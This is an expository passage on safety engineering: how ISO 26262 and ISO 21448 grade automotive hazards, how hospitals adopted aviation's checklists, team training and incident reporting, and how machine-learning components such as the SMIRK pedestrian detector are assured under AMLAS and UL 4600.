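The total determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any score is zero, the hazard receives no ASIL and the company follows its normal quality procedures.

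Suppose a fault in the power steering pulls a car towards oncoming traffic. The crash could kill someone, so severity is 3, and cars often drive near oncoming traffic, so exposure is 4. If the pull is weak and drivers can easily hold the wheel straight, controllability is 1. The total is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which is ASIL B. If the pull is too strong to resist, controllability is 3 and the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D. Severity and exposure are the same in both cases, so the two-grade difference comes entirely from how well engineers expect drivers to control the car.

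*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), compared ISO 26262 with three sets of rules for vehicles or their software, the US military's system safety standard, and DO-178C. Only ISO 26262 uses controllability to grade risk. DO-178C grades software by the severity of the consequences alone. The military standard combines severity with probability for hardware, but for software it replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has.

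In one example, a driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control still on. The system adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but its radar points straight ahead and may stop detecting that vehicle on the curve, so the car fails to slow down and hits it. The hazard has a severity of 3 and an exposure of 2. The standard's guidance suggests a controllability of 0 or 1 when a driver assistance system is unavailable, so the hazard gets no ASIL even though it could kill someone.

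ISO 26262 requires engineers to grade each hazard by its worst situation, so another situation could still raise the grade. But Van Eikema Hommes found no clear evidence for assuming that drivers would react so well, and pointed to confusion among pilots who share control with automated systems. Testing the assumption requires trials with a representative group of drivers, but engineers assign the grades early, often before anyone has designed the displays and warnings that affect how drivers react.

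Van Eikema Hommes suggested using severity alone when reliable data on the other scores are missing. Some in the industry object that this would make cars more expensive, while others reply that mass production spreads the cost. The study compared the texts of standards, not crash records, so it can't show which grading method saves more lives. It does show that an untested opinion about drivers can exempt a deadly hazard from the standard's special requirements.

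The study also found that ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" without specifying precisely what that means for cars. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal performance tests, and ISO 26262 is voluntary. Schildbach notes that it is not a law in the European Union either, although following it can help a manufacturer defend itself in court. An American car maker can therefore choose its own controllability scores without first convincing a regulator, whereas a British nuclear operator must convince one with its safety case.

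### Taking away the driver

An automated car may carry someone who is asleep, blind or unable to drive. Schildbach concludes that the controllability rating will then generally rise to 3. The table shows the effect on hazards with a severity rating of 3.

| Exposure | Controllability 1 | Controllability 2 | Controllability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B | C | D |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | No ASIL | A | B |
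| 1 | No ASIL | No ASIL | A |

Hazards move to the right-hand column, though not every score will reach 3, because someone outside the car may still be able to avoid the harm in some cases. The weak pull on the steering wheel goes from B to D, although the steering is no more likely to fail and the crash would be no worse. A hazard with a controllability of 0 can change even more. If cruise control switches off on a motorway, the hazard gets no ASIL because an attentive driver takes over, but the same loss of speed control in a driverless car could be ASIL D.

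The driver's presence also made it safe to switch off a faulty function. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can be switched off safely, whereas an automated car has to keep steering and braking after a fault, at least until it can stop somewhere safe. This usually requires a second system that can take over. The standard lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two redundant parts with lower grades, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent, for example with separate power supplies. The 2018 edition covers functions that must remain available more fully.

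Replacing a driver also removes skills that no one may have written down. Fowler and Graebner consider it naive to expect fewer accidents just because a computer is supposedly more reliable than a person. Engineers first have to show that the computer can do what the person did. Fowler's criticism of the railway standards applies here too, because an automated driver could be perfectly reliable and still drive badly.

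### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers only behaviour that departs from the designer's intention, so it does not cover intended behaviour that is itself dangerous. For example, an automated car might keep driving towards a person carrying a mattress across the road because its software does not recognise the shape as a person, even though the camera, computer and brakes all work.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that the car industry may have overlooked this possibility. The gap caused less trouble with simpler functions such as airbags, which need to detect a violent deceleration, than with automated driving, which requires a car to interpret almost anything that might appear on a road.

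ISO published preliminary guidance in 2019 and replaced it with *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448. The standard covers harm from gaps in a specification and from limits on what a system can do. ISO's 2021 draft lists possible causes, including failing to perceive the surroundings correctly, coping badly with changes in sensor data, and making decisions that people do not expect. A circumstance that exposes such a weakness, like the mattress in the example, is a "triggering condition".

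The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself. It excludes deliberate abuse, such as using a fake hand to trigger the sensor that detects a grip on the wheel. It also excludes cyberattacks and the faults covered by ISO 26262.

ISO 21448 divides driving situations, which it calls scenarios, into four areas. The examples in the table are for a car that relies on a camera.

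| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1: testers have shown that the car copes with light rain | Area 4: the car would cope with a fallen kite, but nobody has thought of it |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2: engineers know that low sun blinds the camera | Area 3: the car would not recognise a person behind a mattress, but nobody has discovered this |

Engineers can make a known unsafe scenario safe by changing the design, for example by adding radar. They can also restrict the car's operating domain so that it does not drive itself towards a low sun, or hand control to the driver, if there is one. They have to discover an unknown unsafe scenario before they can do any of this, and Ansys' *What is SOTIF* describes discovering such scenarios as a priority of the standard.

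The aim of testing changed as a result. Under ISO 26262, engineers derive safety requirements from a list of malfunctions and test whether the car meets them. ISO 21448 also requires them to look for scenarios missing from their list. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. A company might use traffic statistics to set that threshold, for example at no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres.

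Such a target is hard to reach because there can be many rare scenarios. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous scenarios, and a car meets each one once in a million kilometres on average. The car would then meet one of them every 1,000 kilometres on average. A million kilometres of testing would reveal about 630 of them. Even if engineers fixed all of those without creating new problems, a car would still meet one of the remaining 370 about every 2,700 kilometres.

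Schildbach thinks road testing alone can't solve this, because it would take too long and, strictly speaking, nobody could change the car during the test. ISO's draft therefore combines road tests with simulation and monitoring of cars after sale. Restricting the car to a well-defined operating domain also reduces the number of scenarios. Even with these measures, engineers can't know exactly how many dangerous scenarios they have missed, so they still have to argue that their tests resemble the roads where people will use the car. ISO 21448 applies to systems that use machine learning, but documents such as UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 deal with machine learning more directly.

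### Parts without a known use

Car makers' reliance on suppliers creates a different problem. A company that makes motors or computer chips wants to do its safety analysis once and sell the part to many customers, but a part's hazards depend on the vehicle it goes into. ISO 26262 therefore allows a supplier to analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before knowing exactly where it will be used. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the car maker has to check that they hold.

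This works fairly well for a property such as a hardware failure rate. In Schildbach's example, the safety manual for an electronic control unit gives a rate of three failures in a billion hours. A car maker with an ASIL D limit of ten can use that figure without analysing every logic gate in the unit. It then has seven left for the sensors and other hardware.

Behaviour is harder to analyse in advance. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on the project, describe a flat "pancake" motor for electric vehicles that can be installed in different layouts. One car might have a motor for each wheel, another might have one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and a third might drive only the rear wheels, with either a shared motor or one for each wheel.

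The same failure can have different effects in each design. A motor that suddenly brakes slows both rear wheels if it is on the rear axle, but could pull the car sideways if it drives only one wheel. The supplier has to consider every arrangement a customer might choose, along with the speeds and controls of each vehicle. McDermid and colleagues found this more complex than analysing one actual design. The supplier can shorten the work by assuming a single arrangement, but then the analysis is of little use to a customer who chooses another.

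A section of the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 extends the idea of elements out of context to harm that occurs without a fault. For instance, a camera supplier could state the light and weather conditions in which its product detects pedestrians, and the car maker would compare these with the conditions in which the car is designed to operate.

### Reusing evidence in another industry

Some manufacturers want to use car parts in industrial machines. Car electronics have advanced faster than industrial electronics, and shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic gave companies another reason to look for substitutes. Manufacturers would save time and money if a part with an ASIL automatically qualified for a SIL.

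ASILs do not convert neatly to SILs, because engineers don't derive an ASIL from a target failure rate. ISO 26262 does set hardware failure limits, and the limit for ASIL D falls on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Published conversions usually treat ASIL D as SIL 3, because SIL 4 requires equipment that keeps working despite faults. ASIL B can correspond to anything from SIL 1 to SIL 3, depending on whether engineers compare failure limits, the share of faults that the equipment detects, or the grades as a whole.

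Software has no comparable random failure rate to convert. *Mapping to IEC 61508 software developed to ISO 26262* (2024) uses the standards and earlier research to examine whether engineers can match the software grades in another way.

Working methods transfer more easily than grades. According to *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, careful requirements management, failure analysis and thorough checking typically carry over well between cars and machines. A supplier's test results may also be useful, but its conclusion that a part is safe may not be. A car's control unit might switch itself off after a fault because the driver can take over. If a factory uses the same unit in a robot holding a heavy load above a worker, switching off could drop the load.

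## Hospitals adopt aviation's checklists, team training and incident reporting (1999 to 2026)

Hospitals that wanted to learn from aviation had to adopt its working habits, whereas car makers could adapt a written standard. Interest grew after the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human* in 1999. The institute estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It contrasted this with commercial aviation, which had no deaths in the United States in 1998, and recommended that hospitals report errors and train staff in teams.

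The estimate extrapolated from two studies of patient records, one in New York and one in Colorado and Utah. Critics replied that a reviewer can't always tell from a record whether an error or the illness caused a death. The comparison with aviation is also loose, because passengers usually board in good health, while some hospital patients would die even with perfect care. The report still drew wide attention to hospital errors, and aviation became the most popular place to look for remedies.

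### Checklists in the cockpit

Pilots use two kinds of checklist, as Clay-Williams and Colligan explain in *Back to basics* (2015). They complete a normal checklist whenever they change the aircraft's configuration, for instance before landing, and use a non-normal one in an emergency such as an engine fire. Test pilots have flown the procedures for both kinds beforehand. This is possible because an aircraft is complicated but predictable, so engineers can usually find one best sequence of actions for each condition of flight. Two patients having the same operation, however, may react quite differently.

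Airlines also train crews to work as a team before giving them a checklist. Crews rehearse emergencies in simulators and learn standard ways of speaking to each other. Hospitals often did the reverse. Macrae and Stewart observe that hospitals expected the checklist itself to get people talking and turn them into a team.

The WHO's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies, and make sure they are ready for heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges.

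### Eight hospitals and then a whole province

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the list in eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, then introduced the checklist over up to a month. They followed 3,955 more patients afterwards and found that deaths had fallen by almost half.

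Hospitals around the world quickly took up the checklist. In Ontario, Canada, the government announced that from July 2010 it would publish how often each hospital used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist with one afterward.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
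|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites, each with a full-time data collector | 101, including almost all that performed surgery |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The percentages in the first study represent about 58 deaths before the checklist and 31 after it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it could easily have produced the one in Ontario.

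The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it does not show that checklists are useless. If the measured difference was real, the hospitals had about 64 fewer deaths in those three months. But the study was large enough to rule out an effect in Ontario close to the halving of the death rate that made the checklist famous.

### Why the two results differ

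Supporters of the checklist mainly blame weak implementation. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such self-reported figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist. At one Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, researchers found that staff had fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Ontario also did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals did more than distribute the checklist, running an educational programme or making some other special effort.

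The medical journal BMJ published a debate between the two sides, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had helped create the checklist, objected that Urbach's team had measured its effect too soon and had included minor day surgery, in which patients seldom die. The Ontario data partly weaken these objections. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that was also within the range of chance, and comparing longer periods gave similar results.

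Study design is another possible explanation. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed during the year could have affected the result. People also often work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the operating theatre, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because teams without an observer could still have known about the study.

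Some hospitals also had more room to improve than others. At one of the eight, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections dropped from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist could plausibly have prevented infections by improving antibiotic use. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time can't gain as much this way, which may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

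Deaths after surgery were already falling in many places, so in a study without a comparison group, a checklist can appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. Haynes and colleagues replied that their study took less than a year, too short for such a trend to halve deaths. Existing trends also can't explain the disappointing result in Ontario, because a decline already under way should have made the checklist look better.

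Later studies used comparison groups, but they did not settle the argument. Scotland made the checklist compulsory as part of a national safety programme and helped hospitals introduce it. Deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no similar fall among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of training and coaching, but did not fall at other hospitals in the state. Urbach and his fellow surgeon Justin Dimick pointed out that deaths did not fall statewide, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme probably differed from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande agreed that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from the training's, but argued that a motivated team still needs a tool.

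By the time of the debate, researchers had published one randomised trial of the checklist, covering two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically clear fall in deaths. Critics noted that staff knew which patients were in the checklist group, and that the researchers left out those whose teams had not followed the checklist.

Reviews of surgical checklists have the same weaknesses as the studies they include. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) covered 25 studies with mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, staff received team training and coaching along with the checklist. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall death rate stayed at about 1%. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covered 13 studies. None were randomised, and the largest was still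 the Ontario study.

The checklist probably prevents some complications, especially in hospitals that had been missing basic steps and helped staff use it. Its effect on deaths is much less certain. A large fall in deaths followed compulsory adoption in Scotland, but not in Ontario.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. In 2003, hospitals in Michigan began a joint project to prevent these infections. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units.

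Staff used a checklist to make sure doctors washed their hands, used sterile drapes and clothing, cleaned the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine and avoided inserting catheters in the groin if possible. They also removed catheters that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days over about 18 months. The better-known fall from 2.7 to zero is in the median rate, so at least half the units were reporting no infections.

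The checklist was only part of the programme. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, kept the supplies on one cart, and received regular figures on its infections. Staff stopped any doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The organisers also asked hospital chief executives to stock chlorhexidine. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included it in their catheter kits, but within six weeks of the request, 46 stocked it in intensive care.

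The study had no comparison group, and 48 units supplied no figures from before the programme. But the 53 units with continuous records improved at least as much as the whole group, and Pronovost later found that the lower rates had lasted another 18 months. A randomised trial in other American hospitals found that infections fell faster with the programme than without it. Together these results are good evidence that the programme as a whole prevented infections.

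England tried to repeat this success in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011, under the name Matching Michigan. In adult units, infections fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, which almost equalled Michigan's final rate.

The English units had joined in four groups, however, so researchers could compare those already taking part with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units. Infections caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate, were also falling at the same rate. The programme would have looked successful in a simple before-and-after study.

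For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 transformed the way it worked, five stepped up efforts they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The English organisers had copied most of Michigan's technical content but ran the programme differently.

| Michigan | England |
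|---|---|
| The checklist of procedures was new to the units | The government had promoted similar procedures since 2007 |
| All the units met every six months | Each group attended two training events and did not meet again |
| A university and the state's hospital association led the work | A government agency led the work |
| The organisers asked infection specialists from outside the units to report infections | Each unit decided how to collect and report its figures |

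Many English staff had come to see infection control as a series of harsh government targets. Some suspected that officials would use the new figures to shame them, although the organisers had promised not to.

English hospitals were already adopting the procedures, which may be one reason infections were falling everywhere. Matching Michigan therefore shows that a second programme may add little where the practice has already spread by another route, not that the procedures failed.

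Starting from a high infection rate doesn't guarantee success either. Meddings, Greene and colleagues (2020), in *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units*, studied a later American programme for units with high rates and found no statistically significant reduction in the first two of its six groups.

England did gain a lasting programme, which specialists set up in 2011 to create a standard national system for counting infections in intensive care (*Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*). Without such a system, nobody could have known how English units compared with one another or with those in Michigan.

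### Training people to speak up

Airlines developed team training after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the danger but failed to get the captain to act. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point, and ten people died.

Airlines' crew resource management training teaches captains to invite warnings and junior crew to insist on being heard. Pilots practise this in simulators and repeat the training throughout their careers.

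The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, adapted aviation's team training for surgery. After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together. They learned to challenge one another and to hold briefings before and after each operation, guided by a checklist. Coaches then followed up by telephone every quarter for a year.

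Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had received team training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations (18%) in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 (7%) in the others. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

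This is better evidence than the eight-hospital checklist study because it has a comparison group. But the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, and both groups ended with the same rate. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever they do. When the study compared hospitals with similar starting points to allow for this, the decline was still about 50% greater with training. It could not adjust for unmeasured differences, such as how keen a hospital's managers were, and the order of training had depended partly on which hospitals felt ready.

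*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications also fell. It studied the same programme, so it adds detail but is not an independent test.

A randomised trial published in 2016 by Antoine Duclos and colleagues had less encouraging results. They studied 31 hospitals that already used surgical checklists and randomly chose 16 to receive training based on aviation's. The share of patients who died or had major complications fell from 8.8% to 5.5% in the trained hospitals and from 7.9% to 5.4% in the others. The difference between the groups was too small to attribute to the training.

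Reviewers disagree about the wider evidence. Powell-Dunford, McPherson and colleagues (2017), in *Transferring Aviation Practices into Clinical Medicine for the Promotion of High Reliability*, called the case for checklists and team training "robust", while a summary of Neuhaus, Hofer and Hofmann's *Perioperative safety* (2016) describes the evidence as mixed. The randomised trial supports the more cautious view, but it tested a short programme, whereas pilots are trained and assessed throughout their careers.

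### Reporting incidents without fear

Aviation's confidential reporting scheme also began with a warning that did not reach the pilots who needed it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

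The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975 but soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the scheme. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, look for hazards and issue warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly, but the scheme does not protect anyone who commits a crime or causes an accident.

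England's National Reporting and Learning System copied the practice of collecting incident reports. It received at least two million reports a year, or about 5,500 a day, far more than experts could investigate individually. Macrae and Stewart describe how investigators in the nuclear industry follow up a report by examining how people, equipment and procedures interacted, separately from any manager who might want to assign blame. Hospital inquiries could get caught up in disputes over blame and did not always lead to strong remedies.

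Hospital investigators also have less information. An aircraft carries flight recorders, and its crew follows detailed procedures, so an investigator can establish what happened and compare it with what should have happened. Hospitals have few comparable records, and many of their tasks have no standard procedure. Sometimes only the patient and family have seen the whole course of treatment.

Incident reporting is the weakest of these transfers because hospitals mostly lacked people who could turn a report into a safer way of working.

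### England's independent investigator

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which opened in April 2017, was meant to supply some of those people. The Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* describes it as modelled on Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. In 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), with its own legal basis. The law bars disclosure of most of what people tell its investigators, an arrangement known as a "safe space".

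In 2025, a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended that the new body become part of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can take action against them. The government included the plan in its Health Bill in May 2026. HSSIB (2026) responded that investigators would have to remain separate from the CQC's regulatory work to keep the trust of patients, families and staff.

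The merger would have revived the problem that led the FAA to turn to NASA, because a nurse who admits a mistake to an investigator may worry about what the investigator's employer will do with it. The CQC objected for a different reason, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. The High Court can order the release of protected evidence, so one part of the CQC might have had to sue for material that another part had promised to keep confidential. In a Commons debate that July, recorded in Hansard as *Patient Safety Review* (2026), an MP argued that the Dash review had failed to make the case for abolishing a body less than three years old.

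The government dropped the plan in October 2026, as the charity Patient Safety Learning reported in *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). HSSIB keeps its current legal status under the latest proposals, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's updated fact sheet on the *Health Bill* (2026). It therefore remains an independent public body, separate from the regulator.

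Because HSSIB is independent, it can obtain honest evidence more easily, but it still depends on other organisations to act on its recommendations. Powell-Dunford and colleagues concluded in 2017 that nobody had yet established whether aviation's investigation methods were useful in medicine. The argument for HSSIB still rests mainly on the record of transport investigators and on the reasons people have to speak freely to them.

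### Tools without the systems around them

Macrae and Stewart offer one explanation for many of these disappointments. Hospitals imported visible tools such as checklists and reporting forms, but often lacked the trained investigators, stable processes and system designers that made the tools work elsewhere.

Airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft can leave with something broken. The list can run to more than 400 pages. It might allow an airliner with one failed air-conditioning unit to depart, provided the other works and the crew stays below a certain altitude. Regulators set the core requirements, the manufacturer works out the details, each airline builds them into its own procedures, and engineers and pilots apply them before a flight.

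About one in five surgical operations starts with equipment missing. The WHO checklist includes a question about equipment concerns, but a team that finds an instrument missing usually has no equivalent of those 400 pages. The surgeon has to decide on the spot whether to wait, improvise or cancel.

A hospital could not simply copy the list, because someone would first have to establish what each operation needs and which substitutes are safe, and then keep that information up to date. Aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus do this kind of work because they design the core of the aircraft, coordinate the companies that make its parts, and write the procedures for flying and maintaining it. A hospital buys equipment from many companies, none of which is responsible for how it all works together. England's standards for surgery also encourage hospitals to develop their own versions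 of procedures, which makes a common list harder to write.

Macrae and Stewart also warn against treating healthcare as a single industry, and suggest it is more like 20. Monitoring an anaesthetised patient has something in common with watching a nuclear control room. A family doctor, who often works alone and passes patients on to others, may have more to learn from aircraft maintenance engineers than from pilots.

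Their explanation fits incident reporting very well, as well as the better results in Michigan and South Carolina, where hospitals received coaching along with a checklist. It is harder to reconcile with the randomised trial of team training, in which added support made no measurable difference. The explanation is also hard to disprove, since one can nearly always blame a failure on missing support.

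Both men also had a stake in the subject, because Macrae had helped design England's investigation branch and Stewart was its medical director. This doesn't make them wrong, but in their article they argue from examples and experience and do not test which kinds of support matter.

### Did the borrowing go too far?

Some critics think medicine trusted aviation too readily. Urbach and Dimick called the checklist's public success "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". They warned that hospital staff were tiring of safety programmes, and that an alarming number of these had spread without convincing evidence. Clay-Williams and Colligan worried that ideas lose their original assumptions as they move between industries, while regulators were increasingly making checklists compulsory.

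Others think medicine borrowed too little, copying only the cheapest of aviation's safety practices. Powell-Dunford and colleagues wanted it to adopt independent, standardised investigations like those in aviation. Macrae and Stewart accept that comparisons with aviation have often been simplistic and have annoyed clinicians, but they want hospitals to study how other industries design whole systems and pay specialists to improve them.

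Critics and supporters of surgical checklists disagree mainly over whether the checklists save many lives. The critics Urbach and Dimick still strongly encourage hospitals to use them, because they improve teamwork and give nurses a larger role. Haynes and Gawande, who support checklists, accept that their effect depends greatly on how a hospital introduces them. The critics have the stronger case on deaths, because the studies with the largest reductions can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the training, support and other changes that accompanied it.

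That matters most to a government deciding whether to make a practice compulsory. A rule can require every team to complete a checklist, and Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. It is much harder to require a surgeon to listen when a nurse reports a problem in response to a checklist question.

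## Standards are adapted to narrow machine learning (2018 to 2026)

Unlike hospitals, car makers and plant designers already had detailed safety standards and people trained to apply them, but in the 2010s they began using software that the standards did not fit.

Some cars use cameras to detect pedestrians and brake automatically. Nobody can write rules that pick out every person in an image, so developers use machine learning. They collect images in which someone has marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until its output matches the marks. The finished detector's code mostly multiplies and adds these numbers. No line of it corresponds to a rule such as "a person may be carrying an umbrella", so a reviewer can't check it line by line against a specification.

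Much of what IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require of software therefore no longer serves its purpose. Static analysis can find errors in the arithmetic, but it can't show that the detector recognises children. *AI at work* (2021) noted that IEC 61508 did not yet deal with AI. An international report from 2020 on trustworthy AI referred engineers back to conventional safety functions, such as a light barrier that stops a machine when someone crosses the beam.

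### A pedestrian detector, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, describes a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS sets out its arguments in York's Goal Structuring Notation and mainly covers systems that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into use.

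| Stage | Main evidence | Assumption about the operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the detector must do to prevent each hazard | Engineers have described the roads, weather and traffic correctly |
| Requirements | Measurable targets that experts have reviewed | A detector that meets the targets there is safe enough |
| Data | Checks that the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Engineers know the important ways in which conditions vary |
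| Training | A log of design decisions, and results on test images | The test images resemble what the camera will record |
| Verification | Results from a separate team, using images the developers never saw | These images include the difficult cases |
| Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of expected errors | The car can tell when conditions no longer match the description |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) takes an emergency braking system through all six stages. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage", based mainly on a second network, then rejects images that look unlike the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image,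 the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team designed SMIRK for a very simple operating domain, a rural road on a clear day with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and speeds of up to 70 km/h. SMIRK can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking suddenly for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. They judged that a driver could usually brake in time if SMIRK missed a pedestrian, but could do almost nothing about ghost braking. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole car as given, so following it won't correct a faulty hazard analysis.

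Next, the team turned "brake for pedestrians" into numerical requirements. The detector had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and report a false pedestrian in no more than 0.1% of images. The camera takes ten images a second, so the detector gets several chances to find each pedestrian. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about 2 in a million. But whatever hides a person in one image will probably hide them in the next, so a separate requirement limits how often the detector may miss someone more than once in five consecutive images.

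For the data stage, the team generated 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians, using eight human figures, and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They kept some of the human figures, including the child and the road worker, out of development and used them only in the final tests.

Even specifying a complete dataset is hard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a developer could collect images of them all but still overlook other conditions, such as graffiti on the signs.

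During training, developers decide how confident the network must be before it reports a pedestrian. A lower threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking. AMLAS requires developers to record and justify their choice. In internal tests, SMIRK's network falsely reported pedestrians in 0.42% of images, more than four times the limit. Adding the safety cage reduced this to 0.012%.

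A separate team then ran the final tests, which included 158,066 images of people and shapes within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | Network with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The cage removed 93% of the false detections but multiplied the misses by 14. SMIRK still met all its requirements, because it missed only about 3% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

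The results for each type of pedestrian are more worrying. Across all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the road worker. The network alone had missed him in fewer than 0.1% of his images, but with the cage SMIRK missed him in almost 4%. The cage probably rejected him because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. SMIRK also permanently ignores any object the cage has rejected, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for him at all. SMIRK still passed because the 7% limit applied to all pedestrians together.

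For the deployment stage, the team tested the complete system in the simulator, choosing 25 scenarios to cover 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction. SMIRK started braking in all 25, and never braked in 13 further scenarios with simple shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian twice. Even a perfect detector would not have prevented one of these collisions, in which someone 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. The car had barely slowed when it hit them.

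SMIRK shows that engineers can follow AMLAS from start to finish, but it is weak evidence that the method would make a real car safe. The simulator contained only what the team had put in it, so the network never had to distinguish a person from a dog, a bin or a poster. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### New standards for cars and industry

UL, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Its most useful addition is monitoring after a product goes on sale. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the standard's extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn when a claim in the safety case may be wrong. For example, a safety case might claim that a car will stay at least a metre away from pedestrians.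 If one car often gets closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, there is probably a mistake in the design or the safety case, and the company can correct it before anyone gets hurt.

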